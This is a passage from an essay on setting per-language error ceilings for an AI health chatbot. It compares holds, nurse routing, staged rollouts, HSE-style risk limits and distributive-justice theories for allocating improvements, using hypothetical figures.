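| New model, with a nurse taking uncertain cases in D | 260 | 6,420 |
| New model, with no urgent health answers in D | 600 to 2,000 | 6,760 to 8,160 |

Holding the release causes 2,740 more serious errors a month than releasing the new model everywhere, 600 of them in language D. The best argument for a hold is that it pressures the developer. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that this pressure is strongest when the better-served group includes most of the customers.

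Suppose the developer would never do the extra training after a release, but a three-month hold would make it do the training. People who use language D would suffer 1,800 extra errors during the hold and then avoid 900 a month, so they would make up the loss two months after the hold ended. Across all four languages, that would take about nine months. A hold is therefore hard to justify if a binding deadline would also get the training done.

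Stopping urgent health answers in language D helps only if people have a better alternative. If they call a nurse who makes serious errors 3% of the time, the total number of serious errors falls to 600. If they guess and are dangerously wrong 10% of the time, it rises to 2,000. The developer can't know which is more realistic without asking the people affected.

A warning is easy to add, but the figure in the table is based on the assumption that it stops a quarter of the people who would otherwise have followed a bad answer. That estimate is optimistic if they have no other source of advice.

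A separate operating point for language D could make the model recommend urgent care at a lower estimated risk. The US ban on group-specific cutoffs in hiring does not affect this. Suppose the change halves serious errors but sends 2,400 more people to hospital unnecessarily, or four for each serious error avoided. The trade is probably worthwhile in a city, but less clearly so where the nearest hospital is a day's journey away.

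The most effective option is to pass uncertain cases to a person. Suppose the least confident 40% of answers in language D contain 85% of the errors. Nurses take those 8,000 cases and make serious errors in 1% of them, or 80. The model handles the other 12,000 and makes 180 errors, a rate of 1.5%. If each nurse handles 40 cases a day for 20 days a month, the developer needs about ten nurses who speak the language. The service should also give an emergency number immediately, because waiting for a nurse could be dangerous.

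This works only if the model's confidence separates good answers from bad ones. In the experiments by Salem and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B's confidence scores suited the task poorly. It answered 29% of questions with a single threshold and 8% with a separate threshold for each level of difficulty. A model like that would send nearly every question to the nurses.

On these numbers, the developer should release the new model in languages A and B, and in language D with nurses taking the uncertain cases. It should test that combined service before launch, since the 1.5% is only an estimate. It should also write acceptance criteria for the retrained version now, as a device manufacturer does in a change control plan. If no version has met the ceiling after six months, the developer could send every urgent question in language D to a nurse. That would take about 25 nurses, and the developer would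 then bear the cost of the delay.

### Releasing in stages

In language C, the new model is probably better than the old one, but its error rate may still be above the ceiling. The developer could first give the new model to a tenth of the people who use language C and have clinicians review 1,000 randomly chosen conversations. Suppose the developer decides in advance to restore the old model if the clinicians find 30 or more serious errors.

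| True error rate | Chance of a rollback |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 3% | About 50% |
| 4% | 96% |

This rule reliably catches only large deteriorations. A new model with a rate of 3% would be worse than the old one but still have an even chance of continuing. Passing at this stage doesn't prove that the rate is below 2%, so the developer should keep collecting data until it can test the ceiling properly.

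Even at a 2% error rate, about 20 of the 1,000 people will receive a dangerous answer. Reviewers should therefore review answers within hours, rather than at the end of the month, so that the service can contact those people.

A rollback needs a version to return to, so the developer of the health service should keep the old model ready to run until the last stage ends. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, for example, the rollback command restores the release the current one was developed from, and does nothing if there isn't one. In language D, however, returning to the old model alone would raise the error rate to 9%, so the service should fall back on the nurses there.

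### How strict the ceiling should be

So far, the 2% ceiling is an assumption. A developer could instead derive one from the harm that errors cause. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, does something similar for industrial risks. It limits the annual risk of death to 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for society's benefit, and it treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

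Suppose one serious error in 200 leads to a death, and a typical user asks one urgent question a year. That user's annual risk of death from an error is then the serious-error rate divided by 200.

| Error rate | Annual risk of death |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (new model, language A) | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2% (the ceiling) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 6% (new model, language D) | 1 in 3,333 |
| 9% (old model, language D) | 1 in 2,222 |

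A 2% ceiling matches HSE's limit for the public. Even in language A the risk is far above 1 in a million, so the developer should keep reducing errors after the model passes.

HSE calls for stricter measures when harm is irreversible. If a speech recogniser garbles a text message, the speaker can correct it before sending, so a 5% ceiling might be reasonable. A missed stroke can cause permanent damage even when the patient survives, which is a reason to set the limit below the one derived from deaths alone.

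The comparison with industrial risk is imperfect, because somebody with chest pain is already in danger and the model may reduce that danger. A model with a 3% error rate could save lives where people have no doctor, while one with a 2% error rate could cause deaths if it replaced a nurse line with a 1% error rate. But if the developer raised the ceiling wherever health care is poor, the people with the worst care would also get the worst model. The developer would do better to base the ceiling on the harm and consider people's alternatives when deciding what to do after a failure. If the alternatives are better than the ceiling requires, the developer should lower the ceiling.

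HSE rules out an activity whose risk is above the limit unless the activity can be made safer or there are "exceptional reasons" to keep it. The lack of any better service in language D could be such a reason.

HSE also warns against relying on averages. In the late 1990s, the annual risk of death from gas use in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, but some landlords skipped safety checks and put their tenants at greater risk. HSE therefore enforced and publicized the checks despite the low average.

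The number of tests also affects how strict the gate is. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) models a developer choosing among many candidates, with 100 bad models for every good one. Each test wrongly passes 30% of the bad models and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. The developer clears only models that pass every test, and wants 99% of those it clears to be good.

| Correlation between tests | Tests needed | Good models that pass |
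|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

Correlated tests tend to miss the same flaws, so each one adds less information, but every extra test can still reject a good model. Pollanen recommends the most lenient rule that meets the target. With 20 independent tests, a developer could require 15 passes and keep nearly all the good models.

A rule of this kind would be wrong for languages, because a pass in language A doesn't help someone who asks in language D. Pollanen likewise keeps mandatory requirements as separate checks, all of which a model must pass. The results are still a reason to limit the number of ceilings, reserve them for serious harms and test each with enough cases.

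### Total benefit, priority and a guaranteed minimum

A ceiling sets a minimum standard for everybody, but it doesn't determine which improvements a developer should fund. Suppose the developer of the health service can afford only one of these three.

| Improvement | Errors avoided per million requests | Reduction in each user's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language A, from 0.5% to 0.4% | 800 | 0.1 points |
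| Language C, from 2.0% to 1.5% | 300 | 0.5 points |
| Language D, from 6.0% to 3.0% | 600 | 3 points |

Maximising total benefit, the utilitarian approach that the economist John Harsanyi defended against the philosopher John Rawls, favours language A. Under this approach, an avoided error counts equally whoever benefits, and it is hard to justify 200 additional injuries to the people who suffer them by pointing to a better distribution. But the approach sets no limit on how badly a small group may fare. Because language A has 40 times as many requests, a cut of 0.1 points there outweighs a cut of almost 4 points in language D. HSE rejects cost-benefit analysis as the only criterion partly because such analysis puts no upper limit on anyone's risk.

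Giving priority to the worst-off group favours language D if its speakers are that group. The absolute version, maximin, chooses whatever is best for the worst-off group. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objects with an example in which two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Maximin would give the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though the healthy patient would gain far more. A developer that followed maximin would have to spend its whole budget on a tiny improvement in language D, however many errors it could prevent elsewhere.

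Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* describes a milder version, in which benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, but large enough benefits to other people can outweigh them. In the example, language D comes first if avoiding an error there counts for more than 800 ÷ 600 = 1.33 times as much as avoiding one in language A. Parfit concedes that the view doesn't specify how much priority to give, so the developer has to choose a weight and defend it. The weight depends on how well off people are overall, not only on how well the model serves them. If language D were spoken mainly by rich people with excellent doctors, this view would give its speakers no extra weight.

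The third approach is to guarantee everyone a minimum, which philosophers call sufficientarianism. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* expresses it as a rule that every group's expected benefit must exceed a threshold, much like a subgroup ceiling. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) applies the threshold to individuals and measures the share of people above it. If the developer similarly counted the groups that pass, it would choose to improve language C, the only option that brings another group under the ceiling. Yet this option prevents the fewest errors and does nothing for language D. A developer that reports only how many languages pass has the same incentive to help the failing languages closest to the ceiling.

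In *Enough Is Too Much*, Knight criticises the standard form of sufficientarianism for giving absolute priority to the minimum. On that view, a tiny gain for someone below the threshold outweighs an enormous gain for many people above it. If the new model's error rate in language D were 2.1%, a strict ceiling could block a release that prevented over 2,000 serious errors a month in the other languages. Knight suggests weighing the minimum against other goals instead.

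The proposed gate does this by requiring a decision when a model fails a ceiling, instead of automatically blocking release. In the four-language case, the theories mostly lead to the same decision. Using nurses for uncertain cases produces the fewest serious errors in language D and overall, and it is the only listed option that clearly brings language D under the ceiling. The remaining disagreement is about cost, since the money for ten nurses might prevent more errors in language A.

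### Objections to the gate

The developer can make separate arrangements for Language D users and release the new model to everyone else. So the objection that a ceiling gives a small group a veto over everyone else's product doesn't apply when the developer can identify the group.

The objection is stronger when the system can't identify who belongs to the group, as with many dialects and disabilities. Suppose an undetectable dialect accounts for 2% of requests, and the new model raises the error rate on those requests from 4% to 6%. Releasing the model would cause 400 more serious errors a month in the dialect and prevent 2,140 among other users. Holding it back is right only if an error in the dialect counts more than five times as much as one elsewhere. A short delay to repair the model might be reasonable, but an indefinite one would be hard to defend.

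Developers may also choose groups that are easy to serve. A rule for choosing them would help, such as testing every language with more than a million speakers in the countries where the product is sold. This rule counts speakers instead of current users, so it also includes people who have given up on the model. Any language the rule covers that the developer hasn't tested should count as failed.

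Outsiders could add groups that the rule misses. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) describes a system in which people submit a group that a model serves badly, along with a model that does better on it, which the system then uses for that group. In the experiments, adding groups did not raise the overall error rate or the error rate of any group added earlier. Adding a second model is harder for a chatbot than for the classifiers in those experiments, but a developer could still pay outsiders to find groups that the chatbot serves badly and add those groups to the next test.

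A third concern is that restrictions exclude the people they should protect. If the model stops answering urgent questions in language D, some people will ask in language A, even if they speak it poorly. The errors the model makes with these users would then disappear from the figures for language D and barely affect those for language A. The developer should look for such switching and measure how well the model serves these users. It should also keep any restriction narrow, because a model that gives dangerous advice about chest pain in language D may still be useful for translating a letter in that language.

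Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can copy and run a model once the developer publishes its weights. The developer can't withdraw the release, pass uncertain cases to a nurse, or ensure that users see a warning. Because the release is irreversible, it needs stronger evidence than a hosted service does. The developer could first offer the model through its own service, complete the staged release there, and publish the weights only after it has a clear result for every language.

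However, a failure in language D need not rule out publishing the weights. A university or health service could train an open model on local data without waiting for the original developer, which may have little commercial reason to help 2% of its users. Publishing the weights together with the test questions and the failed result might do more for those users than withholding the model. The risk is that other companies will build health products in language D without reading the documentation. The developer can forbid such products in the licence, but may never find out who has broken its terms.
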